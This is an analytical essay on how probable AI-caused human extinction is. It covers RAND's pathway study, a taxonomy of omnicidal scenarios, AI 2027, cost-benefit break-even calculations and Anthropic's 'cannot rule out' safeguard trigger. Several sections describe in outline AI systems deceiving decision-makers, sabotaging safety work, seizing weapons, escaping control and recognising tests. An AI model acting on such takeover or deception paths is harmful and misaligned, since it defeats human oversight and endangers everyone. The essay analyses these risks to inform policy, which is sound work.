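Most of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration expected very powerful AI within the century but doubted that it would kill everyone. Researchers have tried to answer such doubts by describing how it could, in work ranging from a study of possible methods to a detailed story about the next few years. Such work makes it easy to mistake a possible outcome for a probable one, because readers tend to find an event more likely once they have a cause for it. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters, for example, rated a suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations as more likely when the scenario also included a Soviet invasion of Poland.

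### RAND's search for a path

In May 2025 RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, the scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. A single sound counterexample would be enough to refute this hypothesis.

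The RAND team asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A catastrophe that left enough survivors to rebuild did not count. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the findings on each of the three pathways the team examined.

| Pathway | What extinction would require | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Destruction that reaches people everywhere | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
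| Engineered pandemic | Near-total lethality, global spread and further action against isolated survivors | Not clear whether extinction is likely, but not ruled out |
| Deliberate overheating of the planet | Large-scale, hidden production of very potent greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, but unclear what AI would contribute |

The team considered nuclear scenarios in which a government gives AI a part in launch decisions, AI deceives the people who make those decisions, or AI seizes control of the weapons. Even if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads exploded, Vermeer expects that some people would survive. A pandemic that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

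The team concluded that an AI system would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps by accident. The article's answer to whether AI will kill everyone is that it is "not absurd to say it could", though killing everyone would be immensely difficult.

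The word "conclusively" made the hypothesis hard to refute. The team could not settle the question about pandemics, and it called the overheating pathway only a "potential falsification" because AI's part in it was unclear. In terms of Betz's dilemma, RAND put the burden of proof on whoever says that AI could cause extinction. If the burden had been on the other side, two of the three pathways would have remained open.

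According to The Sociable, the overall result was that AI is "currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own". But the team did not estimate a probability, and doubted that such estimates were useful for policy. The difficulty of causing extinction is a good reason to lower an estimate of its probability, but how much to lower it depends on the abilities of the system attempting it.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that an advanced system need not limit itself to three methods. It also argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of its nine million people, about 0.01 per cent. An AI system that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

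This is a fair objection to treating RAND's three pathways as a complete list. The Dutch example is weaker, because a German army had already invaded the country. A system that took control would still need a reason to kill everyone and the means to continue without them. RAND acknowledges in its report that an attacker might combine methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

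### Five kinds of story

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?" They divide all events in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans into five categories: killings that no one intended, and killings intended by states, by institutions, by individuals or by AI itself. They tell one story for each category.

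In the story where nobody wants humanity to die out, robots gradually take over most jobs and gain legal rights and political power. Farmland becomes more profitable for solar panels than for crops, and most of the remaining people starve. RAND had concluded that extinction was implausible unless someone sought it, but that conclusion covered only the three pathways it examined, which did not include a machine economy that displaces farming.

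The categories are exhaustive because every killing is either intended or not, and every intention belongs to someone. This follows from the definitions and would be true even if AI were harmless. Critch and Tsimerman add that preventing all five kinds of event is logically necessary for human survival. That is correct if "preventing" means only that the events do not happen, but it does not show that anyone must act to stop them, because some might not happen even if no one acted.

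Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities and present the stories "not as inevitable" but as possibilities that people can avoid. Only the story in which AI itself intends to kill clearly ends with everyone dead. The others end with the deaths of most people, almost all people, or "most or all", so RAND might have classed them as catastrophes that humanity survives.

### The arithmetic of steps and paths

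RAND's four requirements, together with a method that reaches everyone, make a path of five steps. Suppose each step has a 30 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. (This figure is invented.) The chance of completing the path is

0.3⁵ = 0.00243,

or about 0.24 per cent. Each step is fairly plausible, yet the whole story is improbable.

Now suppose there are ten such paths and that they are independent of each other. The chance that at least one leads to extinction is

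1 − (1 − 0.00243)¹⁰ ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4 per cent. A critic can therefore be right that each of the ten stories is very unlikely and still be wrong to dismiss the danger as a whole.

The total is lower if the paths share steps. If ten methods of killing people all depend on RAND's four requirements, a system that fails to meet any one of those requirements fails at all ten methods, so the methods are not independent paths.

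| Steps that all ten paths share | Chance that at least one path is completed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 per cent |
| One | 2.3 per cent |
| Three | 1.6 per cent |
| Four | 0.79 per cent |
| All five | 0.24 per cent |

If every method must meet the same four requirements, adding more methods cannot raise the total probability above 0.81 per cent, the chance of meeting all four. A new method therefore adds less to the case for concern than a path that avoids one of the requirements. The story about farmland describes such a path, because it does not require an objective of causing extinction.

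Stories that differ only in detail do not add to the total probability of extinction. If a writer tells one path ten times, changing the year and the name of the company, the ten versions share that path's probability. A list of stories may also omit paths that nobody has imagined.

The totals depend even more on the chance assigned to each step. If each step has a 10 per cent chance, ten independent five-step paths give a total of about 0.01 per cent. If each has a 60 per cent chance, the total is about 55 per cent. Describing more paths does not show which figure is right.

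### What the authors of *AI 2027* thought likely

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one path in great detail. A fictional American company automates its own research, and China steals one of its models. The company then finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety work, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company doesn't slow down, AI systems come to run the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and humanity survives.

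*AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy but calls its scenario "one of many possible futures". The team chose 2027 because they thought superhuman AI was more likely to arrive that year than in any other single year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of having arrived, were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians for AI that matches top human experts as 2028 for the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and 2031 for Eli Lifland. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander asks whether the team really expects events to move so fast and answers, "Sort of no". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario was the future that seemed most likely to the team, but that the real one would probably differ in many ways.

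In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland says that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the main points, such as whether the AI would be misaligned. It then had to fill in details that it knew were improbable, such as the specific goal the AI acquires, which had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance.

The extinction in the race ending was also far from a confident prediction. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50 per cent, because keeping them alive would take few of its resources, and recalls that many of the authors put it close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario. Even someone who accepted the story up to the takeover would therefore have had to treat extinction as only about 50 per cent likely.

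Always choosing the most likely next event can also make a scenario unusually calm. In Lifland's example, some extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the likelier outcome every month will never include one, although the chance of at least one in two years is about 52 per cent. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote two endings partly so that readers would not think the authors more confident than they were. Some journalists did anyway. The group lists an Inc. headline in which an expert "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The authors had not been confident about that year, and even in their story people die in 2030. Lifland accepts that the scenario's name helped draw attention to the date. The team had also wanted the scenario to feel "more pressing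 or real" than an abstract argument, which helps explain both its success and the misreading.

People can check the early steps of a dated scenario. The authors' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. This supports their judgement about the pace of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence about the later steps, in which AI systems deceive their makers, take control and kill people.

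The authors also tried to write a good ending that would work even if making AI safe took longer than a few months, but they could not find one that seemed politically realistic. That may be because such endings are rare, or because the authors' other assumptions left little room for them. Either way, someone counting on a brief slowdown has reason to examine the assumption that a few months would be enough to make AI safe.

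### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an article in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that people would have several chances to stop a hostile superintelligence. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have no reason to remove them until machines could run everything from mines to chip factories. To wipe people out, it would also need autonomous control of weapons capable of mass destruction, or enough new infrastructure to alter the climate. Each of these developments would take time and be visible, so people could intervene.

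The first checkpoint closely matches RAND's requirement that AI survive without human maintainers. Richards and colleagues conclude that extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely", though not impossible. They give no probability, and neither a list of obstacles nor a list of routes to disaster provides one.

The argument from checkpoints also assumes that people who reach one will still be able and willing to stop. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments see robot factories spreading and allow it because each fears falling behind the other. AI systems already make most of the important decisions by then, and Lifland places the point of no return in late 2027, before the factories are built. For the checkpoints to make extinction improbable, someone must notice the danger, have the power to act, and choose to act despite what they stand to lose.

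Richards and colleagues consider whether AI might manipulate people into building what it needs. They recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation, as companies do with phishing emails. Such training might help against existing systems, but its success against human fraudsters is weak evidence that it would work against a superintelligence.

One of their own examples also supports the opposite conclusion. To show that intelligence does not decide which species survives, they say that the spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period by changing the atmosphere. The plants did this without a plan and without passing any checkpoint, as in the scenario where a machine economy starves people without anyone intending it. Someone watching for a hostile AI might miss this kind of process.

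### Joining stories to estimates

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to get probabilities from scenarios. It argues that AI poses a harder problem than Knight's uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but don't know their odds, because with AI nobody can complete the list. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has yet imagined. Analysts who rely on past disasters consider only the first group.

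Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an exercise in which the American government gives insurers a detailed account of an invented terrorist attack, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and asks what it would cost them. They would extend this to AI and ask for the odds as well. An agency would write a detailed catastrophe scenario. Separate underwriters, who are experienced in pricing risks, would estimate how likely it is over a set period and how much damage it would do, and would revise their estimates as real events occur. The agency would then combine the results, publish them with the scenario, and start again with a new one.

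Having different people invent frightening scenarios and judge how likely they are guards against treating a possible catastrophe as a probable one. Carpenter and colleagues expect this separation to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, but acknowledge that it cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

Detailed scenarios are a problem for this method. There is almost no chance that a bomb will explode at one street corner at eleven o'clock on a particular Tuesday, so underwriters who priced that exact scenario would report a negligible risk. They have to price a class of similar events, and their estimate depends on how broad the class is. Carpenter and colleagues accept that analysts must group pathways, and suggest categories such as attacks on power grids and the release of new diseases.

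The risk of human extinction is even harder to estimate, because underwriters can compare an imagined blackout with real ones but have no past human extinctions to learn from. Their estimates would rest on judgment, though if they gave a separate one for each step, critics could at least see where they disagreed.

### What AI systems could not yet do in 2026

The later steps in most of these stories need abilities that AI systems lacked when experts reviewed them in early 2026. For *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They found that leading systems still struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in long tasks. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they concluded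 that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, repeats that conclusion. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. It also reports growing evidence that systems sometimes use limited abilities to undermine control. That evidence, like the escapes from secure tests that Marks described, concerns parts of a path to extinction and not the whole path.

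These findings count against any story in which the systems of early 2026 take over the world. They are much weaker evidence about later systems, and by the end of the year AI agents were completing considerably longer tasks. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability.

### Claims that scenarios can and cannot support

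A convincing path to extinction by AI can refute the claim that such extinction is impossible, but it may raise someone's estimate of the probability only a little. To use invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some barrier makes extinction impossible, and a 2 per cent chance of extinction if there is no barrier. Their overall estimate is 1 per cent. A scenario that convinced them there was no barrier would raise it to 2 per cent. To raise it further, they would need evidence that the steps in the scenario were more likely than they had thought.

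Scenarios give better support to claims about what to watch and where to intervene. Clarke used the Tenerife collision this way, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends modeling pathways to find measures suited to each scenario. Vermeer's proposals include better pandemic surveillance and limits on potent greenhouse gases, which would help whether the attacker was an AI system or a person. People can support both measures without believing that an attack is likely, but deciding how much to spend on them requires a rough estimate of its probability.

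Failing to find a path to extinction is also limited evidence of safety. RAND's nuclear result is a good reason to think that nuclear war alone would not kill everyone, because RAND could compare the number of weapons with the area and population they would have to reach. No similar calculation covers every method that a more capable AI system might use. Concluding from RAND's study that extinction is improbable requires an estimate of how likely the paths it left open are, just as citing *AI 2027* as a warning requires an estimate of how likely each of its steps is.

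## Whether a small chance of extinction is enough to justify policy

Some people who warn about AI say that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be too high, so nobody needs to settle whether the true figure is 1, 5 or 20 per cent. Vice President Dick Cheney made a similar argument about nuclear terrorism in 2001. Cheney treated a 1 per cent chance as a certainty, while others multiply the harm by 1 per cent and compare the result with the cost of preventing it. The two methods can lead to opposite policies.

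### Cheney's one per cent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind described Cheney's argument in a 2006 book and read the main passage aloud in a television interview, PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, about a meeting in Kandahar, Afghanistan, a few weeks before the September attacks. At the meeting, Osama bin Laden had talked with Pakistani nuclear scientists about what might be possible. His deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, was also there, according to Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*.

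Cheney replied that if there was even a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear bomb, the government should treat it "as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that it was "not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence". He moved from possible to probable only in deciding how to act. He did not claim that the help was likely, and by Time's account he spoke of a "low-probability, high-impact event".

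Treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty multiplies it by a hundred. Suppose the CIA had a hundred unrelated reports like this one, each with a 1 per cent chance of being true. On average one would be true, but a government that followed Cheney would respond as if all of them were. It would respond the same way to a report with a 90 per cent chance of being true, so it would have no reason to deal with that one first. Cheney's 1 per cent was also only the chance of an early step, the scientists helping al-Qaeda. Even with their help, al-Qaeda would have faced most of Mueller's twenty barriers to a terrorist bomb.

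The harm done by treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty depends on the response. Questioning the scientists would be sensible at either probability. But take an invented case in which a bomb would kill 500,000 people, and a military attack would prevent the bombing but kill 50,000. If the bombing is certain, the attack saves a net 450,000 lives. If the chance is 1 per cent, the attack prevents 5,000 deaths on average but causes 50,000.

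The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* objects that the doctrine makes mere suspicion the standard for action. A 1 per cent chance backed by good evidence is more than a mere suspicion, but the objection is fair in practice, because an official who has stopped weighing the evidence cannot tell a 1 per cent chance from one in 10,000.

### "Even 1 per cent" arguments about AI

Yoshua Bengio argues that extinction and the destruction of democracy would be so terrible that "even if there was only a 1% chance" of AI causing them, the risk is "not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). In that remark, he does not mention what would have to be given up to avoid the risk. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* paraphrases him as saying that "even a small chance" is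 unacceptable. This is a much stronger claim, because it also rules out a one-in-a-million chance.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones, who had calculated how large a response the risk justifies, made a similar argument in January 2026. Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody has to believe the probability is 90 per cent before acting, because even at 1 per cent "we're willing to take actions that are economically large and meaningful".

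The mathematician Timothy Gowers used a smaller number that October, arguing that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they should, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (Gowers, 2026). In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he explains why he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which was being set up by Jacob Tsimerman, who co-wrote the five extinction stories. Gowers did not share Tsimerman's level of concern, but was unsure how worried he ought to be.

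That figure is right if Gowers means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 5 to 4.9 per cent, since a thousandth of eight billion is eight million. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 5 per cent, the reduction would save only 400,000 lives. The calculation also assumes that the risk is at least 0.1 per cent to begin with. Gowers gives no evidence that mathematicians could have such a large effect, and he reports Tsimerman's view that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more.

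In September 2026, after Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, Axios wrote that almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not know how to make it safe.

The comparison shows how high a 10 per cent risk is by everyday standards. It is too mild in one respect, because people can't opt out of human extinction the way a passenger can refuse to board. But a passenger who stays at home loses only a trip, and forgoing AI could mean losing more. People accept drugs and operations with a 10 per cent risk of death when their illness is more dangerous than the treatment, so whether the risk from AI is tolerable depends partly on what people would face without it.

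### From 1 per cent to a break-even probability

If a measure removes a tenth of the risk of extinction to eight billion people, the expected number of lives saved is 800 million times the probability of extinction.

| Probability of extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 800 |
| 1 per cent | 8 million |
| 1 per cent, treated as a certainty | 800 million |

Eight million lives would justify a great deal of expense, so nobody has to exaggerate a 1 per cent risk to make it important. The exaggeration matters when the measure does harm of its own. Suppose it causes C deaths, for example by delaying new medicines, and adds q to the probability of extinction, perhaps by letting a less careful developer get ahead. If it removes a share f of the original risk p, and the population is N, it saves more lives than it costs only when

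p > (C/N + q) / f.

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The next table applies the formula to a measure that removes a tenth of the risk and causes two million deaths through delay, again with invented figures.

| Extinction risk added by the measure | Break-even probability | Net lives saved if the risk is 1 per cent | Net lives saved if 1 per cent counts as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
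| None | 0.25 per cent | 6 million | 798 million |
| 0.05 percentage points | 0.75 per cent | 2 million | 794 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1.25 per cent | −2 million | 790 million |

In the last row, the measure causes two million more deaths than it prevents, but someone who followed Cheney would expect it to save 790 million lives. They would also have no principled reason to round up the danger from AI but not the danger from the measure. Hansson's symmetry tests are meant to expose this kind of imbalance. If the risk from AI were one in a million, the measure would do more harm than good in every row.

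### Jones's break-even risks for AI itself

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), Jones asks how high a risk of extinction would be worth accepting to get the benefits of AI. He supposes that AI would raise the growth of consumption per person from 2 to 10 per cent a year, but that there is a one-off probability δ that it kills everyone at the start. Let U₀ be the value of the future without AI, and U₁ its value with AI if people survive. Using AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀, so the break-even risk is

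δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

The answer depends on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich. Jones represents this with a number, γ. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 2, the future under Jones's formula is worth 325 times a year's present consumption without AI and about 342 times with it. The gain is small because people who survive are already well off, so the break-even risk, δ*, is only 4.9 per cent. The table gives the break-even risk in several cases, including one where AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

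| γ | Growth of 10 per cent | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10 per cent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 per cent | 93.4 per cent | 57.2 per cent |
| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

Halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, makes a large difference because longer lives and a lower risk of extinction both add years lived. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is below every number in the table, so these calculations would favour AI if people had to choose once between AI with that risk and no AI at all. Bengio, however, called a 1 per cent chance unacceptable.

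Jones doesn't claim that the figures settle what to do about AI. The model leaves out the option of waiting until research has made AI safer, which he says may be the best choice. It also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider the extinction risk worse, and anyone who does should accept less risk than the table suggests.

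Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the break-even risk. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption, it lowers the break-even risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from about 30 to 91 per cent, because all future generations would live longer too. The only break-even risk below 1 per cent that Jones reports is 0.9 per cent, which assumes a γ of 3, no gain in life expectancy and this greater weight on the distant future.

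Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This does not contradict his maxipok rule, because here he considers only the interests of people who already exist. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. The surgery comparison is also incomplete, because surgeons ask for consent and nobody has asked most of humanity for it.

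### What it is worth paying to reduce a 1 per cent risk

Someone could accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction in order to have AI and still want to spend heavily on reducing that risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. As a rough precedent, he notes that Americans gave up almost 4 per cent of GDP during the coronavirus pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

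In Jones's main example, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The best figure falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, and to zero if it is 0.1 per cent, because the money would then buy too little safety. By Jones's approximate formula, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about a third of 1 per cent.

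These results count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think the argument from future generations is too demanding for a democratic government to use, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive.

The weak point in Jones's calculation is the effect of the spending. Nobody knows what share of the risk from AI a trillion dollars would remove, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for this and other unknowns, including initial risks from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Jones was less careful in the interview with Gilson, where he said that people should act because the risk is "there and not zero". In his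 main example, the best response to a risk of 0.1 per cent is to spend nothing, so a nonzero risk does not by itself justify spending.

### Pascal's mugging and very small probabilities

Jones's examples involve probabilities that ordinary insurers would recognise. Multiplying stakes by probabilities gives stranger advice when the probability is tiny and the stakes have no limit. In Pascal's mugging, a problem that Yudkowsky named in 2007, a stranger without a weapon asks for your money and says he has magic powers over an enormous number of lives. Suppose he promises to save 10²⁰ people, and you think there is a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance that he can. The expected gain is

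10²⁰ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 100,000 lives,

so it seems you should pay. If you doubt him more, he only has to promise more.

One way to keep very small chances of extinction from justifying policy is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day according to the mortality tables of the time. But Clarke's objection to dismissing unlikely disasters one by one applies here too. Someone who ignored 10,000 independent routes to extinction, each with a chance of one in a million, would ignore a total risk of about 1 per cent. A threshold also creates an odd jump in how risks are counted. If the chance that eight billion people will die is just above one in 10,000, it counts as about 800,000 expected deaths, but if it is just below, it counts as none.

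Another response is to put an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. In Jones's results for infinite consumption, when γ is exactly 1, the value of wealth has no limit, and the promise of infinite wealth justifies any risk of extinction short of certainty. This is a form of Pascal's mugging in which an AI company makes the promise, and Jones finds the conclusion unappealing. When γ is 2, the value of wealth is limited, and the same promise justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent. Limiting the value of lives would also block the mugging, but once enough people were safe, saving a billion more would count for almost nothing.

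People who say "even 1 per cent" can reply that they don't need to solve this problem, because 1 per cent is not a very small probability. It is a hundred times Buffon's threshold and ten trillion times the chance that the stranger has magic powers. The eight billion people at risk also exist, so there is no need to invent larger and larger populations to reach the conclusion.

I think this reply succeeds against the charge of Pascal's mugging, but only if there is reason to believe the 1 per cent.

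A 1 per cent risk of extinction is not an extreme figure, since it lies between the tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent and the 5 or 10 per cent typical of surveys of AI researchers. But none of those estimates has firm support. The reply also concerns the total risk, not how much one measure would reduce it. A week's work by one researcher might lower the risk by one in a trillion, which would save an expected 0.008 lives if only living people count. Effects that small become important only if something like Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives are counted too.

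### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Regulators of other dangerous technologies already work with small probabilities. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States requires nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, and aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour. It cites a staff paper proposing changes to reactor policy and a progress report on aviation safety, so these numbers may be closer to targets than to legal limits.

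A 1 per cent risk of extinction spread over ten years is about 0.1 per cent a year, ten times the limit for core damage at a nuclear reactor. If 400 reactors each ran at that limit, one core would be damaged every 25 years on average, and the accident might kill no one. The same limit applied to extinction would allow an average of 800,000 deaths a year, so a regulator who wanted AI to be as safe as nuclear power would need a much lower limit.

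The aviation figure gives a rough scale for the aeroplane comparison. At that limit, a ten-hour flight would carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is far more than airline passengers actually face but only a thousandth of a 10 per cent risk. But aviation engineers can check their estimates against millions of flights, while AI developers have no similar data for extinction.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

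The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper by Engels and colleagues, wants AI companies to calculate the risk anyway. In the paper, the "Compton constant" is the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent system. The name comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly approved the first atomic test in 1945 only after calculations put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below a set limit.

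Sources disagree about the limit by up to a factor of 90. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck gave it as about three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, and Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give three in 100,000.

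There may never have been a limit. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. He wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The calculations had shown that burning air, however hot, would lose energy faster than it produced it.

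The physicists found a physical barrier to catastrophe, rather than deciding that a small chance of ending the world was acceptable. Nobody has found a barrier that would stop a superintelligent system from escaping control. Their example supports doing the calculation before the test, but gives little guidance on what probability to accept.

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The underlying paper supports a much weaker claim. It tested how well weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones in four games, and estimated that supervision would succeed between 9.4 and 51.7 per cent of the time at one gap in ability. It describes the games as simplified and says that more realistic tests would be needed to estimate the real risk.

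A single small probability can mislead because risk accumulates over repeated releases. If companies kept building new systems and each one carried a 1 per cent chance of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control would fall to about half after 69 systems. At 10 per cent each, it would take only seven. A company could truthfully call each release low-risk while the total risk became very high.

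### Which AI arguments repeat Cheney's mistake

Cheney's rule is wrong to treat a 1 per cent chance as a certainty and to settle on a response without weighing its costs. Jones avoids both mistakes, as do Shulman and Thornley. Gowers avoids them too, since he weights the outcome by its probability and proposes only that some mathematicians change what they work on.

When Bengio calls a 1 per cent risk "not acceptable", he leaves out what people would have to give up to reduce it, though he does not say that anyone should treat 1 per cent as a certainty. Whether the omission matters depends on what he wants to do about the risk. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, with $30 million. If saving a life is worth $10 million, LawZero would justify that spending by saving three lives on average, which in a world of about eight billion people means lowering the risk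 of extinction by about four in ten billion. But anyone who argued for a permanent ban on advanced AI from Bengio's remark alone would repeat Cheney's mistake, because they would let the size of the possible loss settle the matter however much people gave up under the ban.

The aeroplane comparison also leaves out what would be lost by refusing, although it starts from an estimate of 10 per cent and does not round it up. Türk's demand for "cast-iron guarantees", taken literally, is stricter than Cheney's rule, which at least required a 1 per cent chance. When a speaker says "even a small chance" without giving a number, the argument also rests on bare possibility.

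Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the worst AI could do and more to how companies and institutions use it now. That would make it harder to justify a policy solely by the size of an imagined disaster. But a government that treated a 1 per cent risk as zero would make the opposite of Cheney's mistake. In the example above, it would pass up a chance to save eight million lives.

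An advocate of a permanent ban can avoid both mistakes by arguing that the risk is well above 1 per cent, that extinction is much worse than the same number of separate deaths, or that AI's benefits would be smaller than Jones assumes. Critics can examine each of these claims. The case for safety tests that delay AI by a few weeks depends far less on any of them.

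## "Cannot rule out" as a trigger in company safety rules and law

Anthropic and other leading AI companies have published frameworks for deciding when a new system needs stronger safeguards. Each framework sets capability thresholds, abilities that would make a system much more dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The company tests each new system for these abilities. If the company can't rule one out, it adds the safeguards without waiting for proof that the system has the ability or estimating how likely an attack is.

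Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, the company could release a system with ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. A system that might be over a threshold therefore needed the same safeguards as one known to be over it.

### The release of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stronger safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3. These safeguards are required for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but activated them as a precaution because it "could not rule out the need"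 for them.

Anthropic had evidence for its concern. Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on test tasks related to such weapons, including acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. No test can prove that an ability is absent, so on a strict reading Anthropic could not have ruled out the danger from the previous model either. In practice, "cannot rule out" was a judgement that the chance Opus 4 had crossed the threshold was no longer small enough to ignore, although Anthropic put no number on that chance.

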